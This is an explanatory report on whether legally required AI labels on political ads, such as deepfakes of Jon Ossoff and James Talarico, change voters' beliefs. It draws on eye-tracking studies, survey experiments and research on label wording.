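# Do disclosure rules for AI-generated political ads change what voters believe?

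## What the rules are meant to do, and what would count as changing a belief

Political campaigns now use generative AI to make images, audio and video for ads. Much of this synthetic media (material that someone made or substantially altered with AI) is decoration, but some of it is deepfakes, which realistically depict a real or apparently real person saying or doing something that never happened. According to Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026), 31 U.S. states have passed laws on the subject. Most of these laws are disclosure rules, which let a sponsor run the ad if it carries an AI label, a notice to viewers that AI made or altered the content. Campaign lawyers call a legally required label a disclaimer. A few states instead ban certain political deepfakes, even if they are labeled.

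A campaign video from Georgia is an example of the false impressions that labels have to counter. In November 2025, the Senate campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman, posted a clip in which the state's Democratic senator, Jon Ossoff, appears to say that he has just voted to keep the federal government shut down. He adds that he wouldn't know whether this hurts farmers, because "I've only seen a farm on Instagram." Ossoff never said any of this; the campaign wrote the lines, animated his official portrait and added an AI version of his voice. *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (Reuters, 2026) and *Georgia Rep. Mike Collins' campaign uses AI-generated deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff* (CBS News) both reported on the ad.

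The video carried a small AI notice, although Georgia law did not require one. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Jon Ossoff warned about deepfakes. Now he is one* (2025), phone users could see the notice only by opening the clip full screen and then clicking again to clear a caption that covered it. The columnist had heard about the video from a friend who could hardly believe Ossoff would say such things and had evidently taken the clip as real.

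### From the rule to the vote

Supporters of disclosure rules seldom spell out how a line of small text would protect voters. The full reasoning is that the campaign labels the ad, the viewer sees and understands the label, and the viewer then stops believing that the depicted event took place. Finally, the viewer discards any effect the ad had on their opinion of the candidate and votes as if the ad had never run.

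Psychologists who study safety warnings use a similar sequence. *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* describes a model in which a worker notices a warning, understands it, forms beliefs and attitudes, becomes motivated and finally complies. A problem at any stage can stop the process. The goal in a workplace is a visible act, such as putting on goggles. A political label has a stranger goal, because the viewer has to undo a change in their own mind.

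Any of these steps can fail even if the others work. The campaign may leave the label off. Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican group, later ran unlabeled deepfakes of Ossoff receiving beauty treatments. The viewer may also miss a label that is there. Hany Farid, an expert on faked media, told the broadcaster KEYT that he overlooked the faint "AI-generated" text when he first watched another Republican ad, which depicted the Texas Democrat James Talarico.

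A viewer who reads the notice may still misunderstand it. "AI-generated" is a process label, which describes how someone made the content, while a harm label warns that content is false or could mislead. Most disclosure rules call for something close to a process label, and Stefani Langehennig, a policy scholar at the University of Denver, points out in the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026) that such a warning doesn't tell viewers whether the ad's accusations are true. Viewers who understand that the footage is fake may still think Ossoff said something similar elsewhere. And people who accept that a piece of information is false often keep relying on it in their judgments, which psychologists call the continued influence effect.

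A moderately good result at each of the five links can still produce a poor result overall. If each link held in 80% of the cases that reached it, only about a third of cases (0.8⁵) would get from the rule to a protected vote. This estimate is crude, since some viewers can spot a fake without a label and others would never have changed their vote.

### Four things a label might change

"What voters believe" covers at least four different outcomes, and each needs its own survey question. The questions below are ones a researcher might ask people who had watched the Collins ad.

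| Outcome | Definition | Example question | What a successful label would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event belief | Belief that what the ad depicts really happened | Did Jon Ossoff say that he has only seen a farm on Instagram? | Bring belief down to its level among people who never saw the ad |
| Attitude to the person depicted | Favourability towards Ossoff, or willingness to vote for him | How warmly do you feel towards Ossoff, from 0 to 100? | Return warmth to where it would have stood without the ad |
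| Attitude to the sponsor | Favourability towards Collins | How warmly do you feel towards Collins, from 0 to 100? | Open to dispute; some supporters of labels would welcome a fall |
| Trust in political media generally | Confidence that other political videos and news are genuine | How often are the political videos you see online real? | Leave trust in genuine material intact |

A label could correct event belief without improving a viewer's opinion of Ossoff. The viewer might learn that he never mentioned Instagram but still think he does not care about farmers. Some of that negative opinion may be reasonable, because the ad combined invented words with Ossoff's real vote against ending the shutdown. A viewer who rejected the quotation but held the vote against him would have made no factual mistake. The Talarico ad is harder to classify, since the fake Talarico recites social media posts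 that the real one wrote years earlier. Whether "he said that" counts as a false belief depends on whether "said" refers to writing the posts or to reciting them on camera.

The label might instead change only what voters think of the sponsor. Viewers who saw that the Ossoff clip was fake had no false belief about the event to correct, but they could still think less of Collins for making it. When the AI label causes such a drop, researchers call it the sponsor penalty. The Georgia video drew a similar reaction even among conservatives. A rival Republican's campaign mocked Collins, and a conservative radio host called him a "dirtbag" on air, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Voters back AI rules as campaigns' fake videos, deepfakes prompt concerns* (2026).

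Labeling some videos could lead viewers to trust political media too much or too little. They may infer that unlabeled videos are genuine, an effect known as implied authenticity. Or they may start to doubt everything, which helps politicians dismiss real recordings as fakes, a benefit known as the liar's dividend. Neither effect would show up in a study whose questions were only about Ossoff.

### How an experiment isolates the effect of a label

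To test whether labels change beliefs, researchers use survey experiments, in which they randomly assign respondents to see different versions of the same message. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference between them comes from the version they saw or from chance. Comparing people who noticed a label with people who did not is weak evidence of the label's effect, because those who noticed are probably more attentive, more suspicious or watching on a bigger screen, and any of these could explain what they believe.

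Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income (a regular payment to every citizen) on a page that resembled the BBC's news site. For about half, the article ended with a small "AI" icon and a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated it. The rest, the control group, saw no label. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and interest in learning more by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. Support for basic income barely changed (a fall of 0.022 points on a five-point scale), and neither did general concern about online misinformation (a fall of 0.014). The article contained no faked speech, so the result shows only that a label can change how people judge content without much changing their view of the policy it discusses,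 and the effect of labels on deepfakes of politicians would have to be tested separately.

An experiment's control group determines what it can measure. In an invented example, people who see no ad rate Ossoff at 50 out of 100, people who see the ad without a label rate him at 45, and people who see it with a label rate him at 46. Researchers who ran only the labelled and unlabelled groups would correctly find that the label raised his rating by one point. Without the group that saw no ad, they could not tell that the labelled ad still lowered his rating by four points.

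Wang and colleagues also preregistered their study, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting any answers. They varied the label, the slant of the article and whether respondents first read a short explanation of generative AI, which makes seven possible effects, counting combinations. With four outcomes, that gives 28 comparisons. Under the usual standard, which lets a chance difference pass as real one time in twenty, one or two of the 28 would look like discoveries even if nothing had any effect. Preregistration stops researchers from presenting these chance results as predictions. It also makes wrong predictions visible. The team had predicted that the explanation would strengthen the label's effect on perceived accuracy, but the explanation weakened it. They also reported that the label softened the effect of a one-sided article on readers' interest, but noted that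 this was not among their registered hypotheses, so it deserves less weight.

### Reading the size of an effect

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out the answers are. When answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on persuasion by chatbots, 3.7 points on a 0–100 scale of policy support equalled 0.15 SD, so one SD was about 25 points and an effect of 0.2 SD would be about 5 points.

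If an ad lowered warmth towards Ossoff by 0.2 SD, the average viewer would feel about as warm towards him as the 42nd person out of 100 in the control group, ranked from coolest to warmest. A randomly chosen viewer would give a lower rating than a randomly chosen person in the control group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the ad had no effect. The two groups' ratings would overlap almost entirely, but a shift of that size could still matter in a close election if it lasted and affected votes.

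Studies need large samples to detect small effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 SD, a study needs roughly 390 people in each group. In the invented example above, the ad did 0.2 SD of damage, but the label repaired only one point, or 0.04 SD. Detecting that repair would take about 9,800 people per group, and many label experiments are far smaller. When one of them finds "no significant difference", the label may have had no effect, or an effect too small for the study to detect. An equivalence test helps distinguish these possibilities by checking whether the data rule out any effect above a chosen size. The chatbot researchers ran one and could exclude an effect of their AI label larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

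Asking viewers whether an ad was convincing or well made doesn't show whether it changed their beliefs. Defenders of such ratings point out that people who call a message persuasive also tend to hold the view it promotes. *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) explains that this cannot establish that the better-rated of two messages changes more minds. A Georgian who already disliked Ossoff might praise the Collins ad and report a low opinion of Ossoff, even though the ad had changed nothing. A labelled deepfake could also strike people as poorly made and dishonest while doing as much harm as an unlabelled one. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness* (2007) finds these ratings useful where actual effects are difficult or impossible to measure, but a randomised experiment can measure an ad's effects directly.

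Asking people how an ad changed their opinion is no more reliable. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) found that respondents often report how much they like or dislike something instead of how much their opinion changed. When Barari, Coppock and colleagues (2023) asked a question of this type about Donald Trump's federal indictment in *Are Trump's Indictments Rallying His Base?*, the answers split along party lines and implied implausibly large effects. Attitudes measured in randomly assigned groups are a better guide, even to behaviour. Across 317 studies, *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) found that the relative effectiveness of messages was much the same whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or actions.

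### Reasons for disclosure that do not depend on persuasion

A label that changes nobody's mind has not necessarily failed. One old argument for compulsory disclosure is that respect for people's autonomy requires giving them information, whatever they then do with it. Todd Jones, the Republican legislator who has sponsored Georgia's deepfake bills, mixes this argument with the one about belief. He has said that voters have to know what a candidate actually thinks, and also that he wants them to "confidently distinguish fact from fabrication." The public seems to want the information too. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites research in which social media users said they would prefer labels on all AI-generated content. In *Labeling AI-Generated Content*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2023) also allow that telling people where content came from may have value apart from any effect on deception.

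The best-known sceptics are the law professors Schneider and Ben-Shahar (2010), who argued in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that compulsory disclosure in general neither informs people nor improves their decisions, largely because people cannot use the information. Their later essay in The Regulatory Review, *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), lists campaign finance among the fields where lawmakers rely on it. *Disclosure as Distribution*, a response to their work, disputes the word "failure", which makes sense only against a stated goal. That is a fair reply as far as decisions go, but even if the goal is to serve a right to know, viewers must notice the label and understand it, which they cannot do when a caption hides it on a phone.

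Disclosure rules could also work by deterring campaigns. If admitting to AI use is embarrassing, some campaigns will not make the deepfake, and voters will benefit without reading a label. Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, cites a November 2025 study which found campaigns wary of generative AI because they feared how the press and public would react, though by mid-2026 that reluctance seemed to be fading. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted others less for disclosing AI use, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. But this loss of trust affects campaigns that comply, and without enforcement, a campaign can avoid it by making the deepfake and leaving off the label. Survey experiments cannot measure deterrence because the researchers make the ads themselves.

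Disclosure also leaves a record. A sponsor who labels an ad has admitted to using AI, and a rival, reporter or regulator can cite that admission without forensic proof. The record doesn't have to appear on screen. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) describes how researchers can estimate spending on AI ads from the reports that campaigns file with the Federal Election Commission and with state agencies such as Washington's Public Disclosure Commission. People can use such filings to hold a campaign to account even if no voter looks at them.

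## Whether viewers see the label and understand it

A label can correct a false belief only if viewers see and understand it, and many do not. Before campaigns had AI tools, researchers found that people often overlooked the notices that platforms put on political ads to show who paid for them, or forgot them within minutes. Experiments with AI labels have found the same problem. They have also found that the phrases that best convey that AI made something differ from those that best convey that it is misleading.

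Viewers miss labels partly because people can read small text only at the centre of their gaze. Someone watching a candidate's face will miss a line at the bottom of the screen unless they look down at it. The line also competes for attention with movement, captions and speech. Florida's label is a 16-word disclosure that the sponsor used generative AI to make all or part of the video. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, it needs four seconds on screen, and longer if the viewer has to find it first. On a phone the type shrinks with the picture, and the app may lay its own text on top, as happened with the Collins video.

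A notice at the end of an ad reaches only people who are still watching, and only after the ad has made its impression. Bridge Michigan described a Michigan ad in which an AI-generated version of the state's attorney general, Dana Nessel, speaks the notice at the end, beginning "Michigan law requires me to tell you". A spoken notice can reach people who aren't looking at the screen, but not those who have scrolled on or turned the sound off. Many social media users also try to avoid political content, which prompted the eye-tracking study *I probably just skipped over it*.

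### Who looks at a sponsor notice

In *Invisible transparency*, Jost, Kruschinski and colleagues (2023) tracked the eye movements of 177 German students as they browsed a mock Facebook feed. One of the seven posts was an ad from a German political party, with one of three notices: "sponsored", which Facebook used in Europe until March 2019; "sponsored – paid for by" and the party's name, which replaced it; or the longer notice in a blue frame, which the researchers added to make it stand out. They counted a student as having looked at the notice if their eyes rested on it for at least 80 milliseconds. Afterwards they asked the students how many of the posts had been sponsored, and counted "one" as correct.

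| Notice on the ad | Looked at the notice | Remembered one sponsored post | Remembered, among those who looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" | 36% | 10% | 5% |
| "Sponsored – paid for by [party]" | 41% | 18% | 19% |
| The longer line in a blue frame | 43% | 49% | 73% |

Fewer than half of the students looked at the notice, whichever version they saw. Barely more students looked at the blue frame than at the plain line, but each of those two groups had fewer than 40 students, so the study could have reliably detected only a gap of about 30 percentage points or more. Students who did look spent an average of 1.2 to 1.5 seconds on the notice, which is enough to read five or six words, so few of them would have finished the sentence Florida requires.

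The frame had a much larger effect on memory, but the recall figures probably overstate how well all three notices worked, because "one" is an easy guess when a feed contains a single party ad. Of the 103 students shown the word "sponsored", ten gave the right answer, but only two had looked at the notice. The other eight must have guessed or worked it out from the post. Comparisons with the "sponsored" notice are also weaker than the comparison between the other two, because the team tested it in February 2019 and the others that November and December.

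Participants were more likely to see the notices in the laboratory than they would be in a real feed. They were undergraduates with a fairly strong interest in politics, they knew that a machine was tracking their eyes, and they spent about 14 seconds on the ad.

Binford and colleagues tracked the eyes of 120 people and had a more positive result on attention, as participants did look at Facebook's "paid for by" line. But the line did not help them understand who had paid. Both teams therefore found that people can look at a notice without taking in its content.

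A label's format affects how much viewers take in. Boerman, van Reijmersdal and Neijens, in *Using Eye Tracking to Understand the Effects of Brand Placement Disclosure Types*, tested notices about product placement in television programmes on 149 viewers. A sentence combined with a logo did most to help people recognise the advertising, and a logo alone did least. Evidence on AI labels in commercial video is consistent with this. The research company MediaScience tested four label formats on 900 Americans and found that text labels made viewers more aware that AI had been involved, according to ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds*. A campaign that meets its disclosure duty with a small symbol is likely to inform fewer people than one that uses words.

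### AI labels on campaign ads

Scott Babwah Brennen and his team at New York University's Center on Technology Policy ran an early test of state-required labels. As he explained in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), participants in an online experiment watched two ads for invented candidates in invented county commission races. The ads carried Florida's label, Michigan's label or none. Michigan's label states that the video "has been manipulated by technical means" and shows "speech or conduct that did not occur".

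The labels had small effects, which Brennen attributed partly to many viewers not noticing them. As many as 37% of respondents recalled no language about AI, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. That figure may include people who read a label, because the Michigan label doesn't mention AI.

People are no better at remembering labels on news pictures. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image, with and without a credit or label. When asked later, participants remembered poorly where the picture had come from.

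The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), the trade association of the people who run campaigns and make their ads, ran a more realistic test and presented the results in March 2026. The researchers wrote a mock ad in which a mayoral candidate promotes himself and contrasts himself with his opponent. They made two versions from the same script, one with no AI-generated content and one with AI generating the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Different respondents saw each version with or without the line "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence". The researchers chose that wording because it was the vaguest that any state law then required, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. They also varied the type size. Respondents recorded their reactions moment by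 moment as they watched.

Approval of the message fell sharply when the disclaimer appeared, while attention to the ad rose as viewers began to scrutinise what they were watching. The disclaimer had this effect even on the ad that contained no AI material, so viewers were reacting to the words and not to flaws in a synthetic face. Disclaimers in larger type measurably lowered trust, while many viewers did not notice those in smaller type. Viewers who knew the technology well were less likely to report a loss of trust.

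AAPC's *Disclosed But Not Understood* (2026) reports only in general terms that voters may read disclaimers differently than policymakers intended. In their reactions to the AI-free ad, for example, viewers seem to have treated a notice about how the ad was made as a reason to doubt its message, although the notice did not identify anything false in the message.

Neither Campaigns & Elections nor the association's summary gives the sample size, the share of viewers who missed the small type, or the trust ratings. "Many" could therefore mean a quarter of the audience or most of it, and the result can't be compared with the 37% from New York.

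The association also has a stake in the answer because its members make the ads that must carry the labels. Of the consultants it surveyed in 2026, 59% used AI at work at least weekly, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). Well before the study came out, the association was lobbying for narrower rules and warning that voters might be put off "before they hear your message," according to AAPC's *October 17, 2024 Advocacy News* (2024). Julie Sweet, its director of advocacy, has since presented the findings as a lesson for policymakers who regulate too hastily.

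That interest does not make the results wrong, but it shows in the association's description of lost trust as a "penalty". The law's supporters want viewers to lose trust in deepfakes, so lost trust is a harm only when an honest ad carries a misleading disclaimer. The study measured trust and approval, which cannot show whether viewers ended up with a more accurate idea of what the candidates had said. The researchers also picked the vaguest wording in use, so their results may not apply to a label that specifies what the campaign faked.

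The finding about type size deserves more confidence, because Brennen's team and Jost's, who had no such stake, also found that people commonly overlook notices. If large type reduces trust and small type goes unseen, campaigns have an incentive to use the smallest type their state's law allows.

### What people think the words mean

An earlier experiment by Epstein, Fang, Arechar and Rand examined how people understand different label terms. According to MIT Sloan's summary, people associated "AI generated" and "AI manipulated" most closely with content made using AI. They associated "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content, whether or not AI had produced it.

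The New York experiment found a similar split between two real legal texts. Brennen's team asked respondents which technologies they thought were used to make the ads. Those who saw the Michigan label generally chose things like video editing, as did people who saw no label. Respondents tended to think of AI only when the label named it. Another phrase in use, "digitally altered", does not name AI either and probably also makes viewers think of ordinary editing, though the team did not test it.

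Mistaking AI for video editing may not matter much for correcting beliefs, as long as viewers understand that the speech never took place. The technology question doesn't measure how many viewers understood that. The Michigan label states it only in its second half, after nine words that are likely to use up the second or so of attention viewers give the label.

Viewers can also read too much into a neutral phrase. In 2024 Meta began putting "Made with AI" on AI-generated photos. The label also appeared on photos whose owners had used AI only for minor edits, such as extending a background. They objected to what they saw as a punishment, and Meta revised the label, as Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* recounts. Their objections suggest that they expected others to take the phrase as an accusation. In a campaign ad, the same words could refer to a cloned voice or a retouched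 sky.

People may understand a label without trusting it. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) summarises work by Gamage and colleagues, who varied the tone, colour, icon, position and level of detail of AI labels. Every design led people to think that the content was AI-made or edited, but their trust in the label depended on the design.

### Why surveys overstate noticing

In most of these experiments, participants have agreed to watch the labelled ad. It appears alone on the screen, with nothing else to scroll to, and they expect questions about it. People watching television may be cooking or looking at their phones when a labelled ad plays, so they may be less likely to notice the label.

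Viewers seem to pay much more attention to a label when it isn't competing with other posts. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska (2026) showed 30 people faces labeled "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", or unlabeled, and recorded their eye movements and electrical brain activity. The labels drew attention early in the brain's response to the image. By contrast, only about two in five of Jost's students looked at a notice in a feed of seven posts. Recall also differed between settings. In an older experiment that Jost and colleagues cite, 68% of participants remembered that a particular post carried a "sponsored" notice, compared with 19% in Jost and colleagues' feed, though the two studies differed in other ways as well.

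A survey can overstate a label's effect if people notice the label more often in the survey than in a real feed. Suppose 60% of people in a survey notice a label, and it lowers belief in a faked event by 10 points on average across everyone surveyed, with no effect on those who miss it. If only 20% notice it in a real feed, the average effect there will be about 3 points. Repetition could make up some of the difference, since campaigns run the same ad many times and a viewer who misses the label once may notice it later. But people who ignore small print tend to keep ignoring it, so seeing an ad five times helps less than five independent chances to notice the label would.

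Hardly any field data exist on whether viewers notice or understand these labels on political ads. Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections*, complained of limited data and opaque ad disclosures after the 2024 election. Brennen told Jackson (2026), in *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it*, that voters typically do not notice disclaimers in ads.

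The closest available evidence comes from commercial ads. According to a marketing blog post, Mobilocard's *48% of ad buyers think viewers reject AI creative* (2026), researchers at New York University and Emory University found that clicks on AI-made ads fell by 31.5% once the use of AI was disclosed. If that figure is right, at least three in ten of the people who would otherwise have clicked must have noticed the disclosure. But people who are about to click on an ad are its most attentive viewers, and most people who see a campaign ad never consider clicking on it.

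Polls are even less helpful. Rafferty (2026), in *43% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign*, reported a Scripps News survey three weeks before the midterm elections. Only voters who had discovered their mistake said yes, since anyone still fooled would have answered no. The 43% also does not separate people who missed a label from people who saw an ad without one.

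## Whether a label makes people disbelieve the faked event

An AI label can correct a false belief only if people would believe the deepfake without it. In 2020, Barari, Lucas and Munger tested whether people do, for *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*. They worked with industry partners and a professional actor to make new fakes, including one of an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, who had run for the Democratic presidential nomination that year. They placed it in a mock Facebook feed among real news stories, as a video for some respondents and as audio or text for others. The video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, about the same share as the audio (44%) and the text (42%), according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*.

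The content of the fake mattered far more. The same respondents, a nationally representative sample of 5,724, later judged whether eight news videos were real or fake. Only 21% spotted a deepfake in which Hillary Clinton makes an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% spotted one in which Donald Trump announces his resignation. A campaign that wants people to believe its deepfake therefore has reason to keep the invention modest, as in the Talarico ad.

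Other comparisons of video with text disagree, partly because they measure different things. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* tested political deepfakes that a first-year undergraduate had made quickly with easily available online tools, comparing them with text and synthetic audio on 443 people. The videos created false memories of invented stories about Irish politicians such as Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald, but they may have done no better than plain text, according to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested 2,085 people and found that fake videos of a scandal damaged an innocent politician's reputation while text-only fakes did not. Dan's result concerns attitudes, emotions and voting intentions. Both findings can be true if a video hurts a politician more than a written story does without convincing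 more people that the event took place.

Video generators have improved a great deal since 2020. In Utah Valley University's *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security Phase II* (2026), 58.7% of participants thought synthetic videos were real, and only 16.4% correctly identified a deepfake after viewing it. People who called themselves extremely familiar with deepfakes did no better than people who knew nothing about them. The most confident participants were three times as likely to be wrong, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. The Utah researchers and Barari's team used different videos and questions, so the rise from 42% to 58.7% doesn't measure how much the technology has improved.

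Runway, which makes a video generator, has also tested its own product. For *The Turing Reel*, 1,043 people each judged ten real and ten generated clips in January 2026. They were right 57.1% of the time, and fewer than one in ten did reliably better than guessing. Runway benefits when its videos look real, and the five-second clips had no political content. Half of them were fake, a far higher share than in a real feed, but that may not matter much. In five experiments with 2,215 people, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and Singh (2024, *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*) found that the proportion of fakes had no significant effect on how well people told them apart from real speeches.

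Tech Policy Press' *A policy playbook to inoculate the public against AI text falsehoods* is more reassuring. It argues from 24 randomised trials with more than 33,000 participants that people have become harder to fool with AI images and now find deepfakes less credible than they did a few years ago. But published trials lag behind the technology, and the playbook attributes part of the change to crude fakes with errors such as seven-fingered hands. As those errors disappear, viewers will depend more on labels.

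### What labels did to belief in faked images

The most detailed evidence on label wording comes from *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), which reports two preregistered survey experiments with 7,579 Americans in total. Each respondent saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. A control group saw the post without a label, and everyone else saw it with a small banner under the image.

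Respondents first said how likely they were to share the post or interact with it in other ways. After unrelated tasks, such as logic puzzles or questions about their personal values, they rated on a five-point scale whether they believed the post's main claim. The claims included that Trump had confronted New York police officers while they arrested him and that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism. The delay was useful because a question asked directly under a label partly tests whether people can repeat what they have just read.

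The October 2023 experiment had 3,223 respondents and 14 posts, and tested four labels modelled on policy language and existing platform labels. The December experiment had 4,356 respondents and 29 posts, and varied what the label said. Some labels stated how the image was made, some warned that it "could mislead people", and some did both.

Labels of all kinds lowered belief, by an average of 0.21 SD in October and 0.25 SD in December. The table shows how the effect varied with the label's wording. Each 95% interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. The paper doesn't report the figures marked "about", which are calculated from its averages.

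| Label | Experiment | Fall in belief (SD) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI-Generated" | October | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.24 |
| "False" | October | 0.23 | 0.12 to 0.33 |
| "Manipulated" | October | 0.27 | 0.16 to 0.37 |
| Generated using AI | December | about 0.23 | |
| Could mislead people | December | about 0.21 | |
| Generated using AI and could mislead people | December | 0.34 | 0.24 to 0.44 |
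| Edited or digitally altered and could mislead people | December | 0.28 | 0.18 to 0.38 |

In October, the label "Manipulated" lowered belief by 0.13 SD more than "AI-Generated", a difference unlikely to arise by chance alone. The 0.09 SD gap between "False" and "AI-Generated" could be due to chance. The result for "Manipulated" favours wording like Michigan's, which calls a video "manipulated", over Florida's, even though Michigan's wording led few people in the New York experiment to think of AI.

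The October figure for "AI-Generated" comes closest to what most disclosure rules require, but it may understate the effect. A plain AI label reduced belief more in December, and more still in a German study. *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, tested 877 Instagram users in Germany in April 2025. Each participant saw twelve mock Instagram posts, mostly on political topics. Six contained real news photographs and six contained AI-generated or AI-altered images, three of which carried a label in the labelled groups. After each post, the researchers asked whether the event in the image had taken place. An "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.27 SD.

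Converting these effects to points on a five-point scale requires an assumption about how widely the answers varied. In the German data, one SD was about a third of the scale's length, which would be roughly 1.35 points on a scale from 1 to 5. If Wittenberg's respondents varied as much, the December average of 0.25 SD was a fall of about a third of a point. That is the same as one viewer in three moving down one step, say from 4 to 3, and nobody else changing their answer. For October's "AI-Generated" label, the equivalent would be about one viewer in five.

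If 42% of people believe an unlabelled fake, as in the Warren test, and belief follows a bell curve, a label that lowers belief by 0.25 SD would leave about 33% believing it. A label that lowers belief by 0.14 SD would leave about 37%. These estimates are rough because they combine studies of different media from different years. Still, most of the people the fake deceives would go on believing it.

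Wittenberg and colleagues had no group that saw no post, so they could not measure how much of the damage a label repaired.

*It Works When It Works* reports another pair of experiments, in which AI labels on political images persuaded people that humans had played less part in making them but did not change how truthful people judged the images to be. The type of image may explain the difference in results. Learning that AI made a photograph removes the reason to believe a claim if the photograph is the only evidence for it. But people who already accept a claim, such as that a border is crowded, can admit that an image illustrating it is synthetic and still believe the claim. Campaign ads use both kinds of image. The Collins video is mostly the first kind, because the clip was the only evidence that Ossoff had mentioned Instagram.

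However, viewers don't always judge a claim separately from its picture. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people in which labels on AI images in political news posts lowered belief in the posts even when the claims were true.

### Why two warnings did less than their sum

A label that disclosed AI use and warned that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 SD, more than either message alone but less than the sum of their separate effects, about 0.44 SD. The combined effect was also 0.10 SD smaller than the sum when the label called the image "edited or digitally altered" instead of AI-generated.

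This gap could be due to chance. Its interval runs from a shortfall of 0.25 SD to a bonus of 0.04 SD, so the effects of the two messages may simply add together. The evidence that they overlap is stronger for a related question about how credible the image itself looked. On that question, the effect of the combined labels was 0.19 SD smaller than the sum of their separate effects, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

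The most likely reason is that both messages lead viewers to the same conclusion. Someone who reads "generated using artificial intelligence" under a picture of Trump fighting the police will usually infer that the fight never happened, so a warning that the picture could mislead adds little. Respondents' ratings support this. In December they said the AI label helped them judge whether the content was true more than the label warning that it "could mislead people" did, although only the latter mentioned deception. "Could mislead" is also hedged, which may explain why they found it less helpful.

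Two other mechanisms would produce the same pattern. Both messages appeared in one small banner, so respondents who overlooked it missed both. Some wrote in comments that they hadn't noticed it at first. Other respondents never believed the claim, so no label could lower their answer further.

The German results fit the explanation that the messages overlap. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared an "AI-generated" label with one headed "Misleading", and the two lowered belief almost equally, by 0.27 and 0.28 SD. The text under "Misleading" also stated that AI had generated the media, so although they present the comparison as a process label against a harm label, it in effect tested whether adding a warning to an AI disclosure makes it work better. They found no sign that it did, but the study was small enough to miss a modest benefit.

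For lawmakers, this means that a longer label may bring little extra disbelief, and fewer viewers may finish reading it.

### From images in a survey to ads in a campaign

To avoid harming respondents, Wittenberg and colleagues left out of their experiments any images that they thought might be especially persuasive or that made serious allegations of personal misconduct. Attack ads often consist of such allegations. A label might work less well on more persuasive material, or it might work better if viewers are readier to doubt an extreme charge, and the experiments can't show which.

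There is less evidence on labelled video. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024) showed 204 people about 50 short clips of President Biden, each captioned either "actual video" or "Deepfake". The participants then read statements from the clips and recalled whether each had come from a real or fake video. They were right about 93.8% of the deepfakes and 84.2% of the real clips.

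The study can't show whether the labels caused these high scores, because nobody saw the clips without labels. Some statements were obviously fake, such as one in which Biden favours giving the White House a more politically correct name. The participants, whose average age was under 22, also knew they would be watching videos with captions about authenticity. The study does show that attentive young viewers can remember a clear label on a video for the length of a session, but its labels used the word "deepfake", which is blunter than the wording campaigns have to use.

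Fact-checks are a closer parallel because researchers have tested them on damaging deepfakes of named politicians. In 2021, Hameleers and colleagues showed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands either a real political address or a manipulated one. The American fake made Nancy Pelosi appear to sympathise with the Capitol rioters. Fact-checks reduced belief that the videos were real, but some of the harm to the politicians' reputations remained, according to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*.

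Campaign ads also run repeatedly over weeks, whereas Wittenberg's respondents saw one post and answered a few minutes later. Corrections often lose their effect within days or weeks, according to *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*. If AI labels fade in the same way, a voter who saw the Collins ad in September might disbelieve it that evening but vaguely remember it as genuine in November. Seeing the label again could restore its effect, but Wittenberg and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that labels become less effective as people see more of them.

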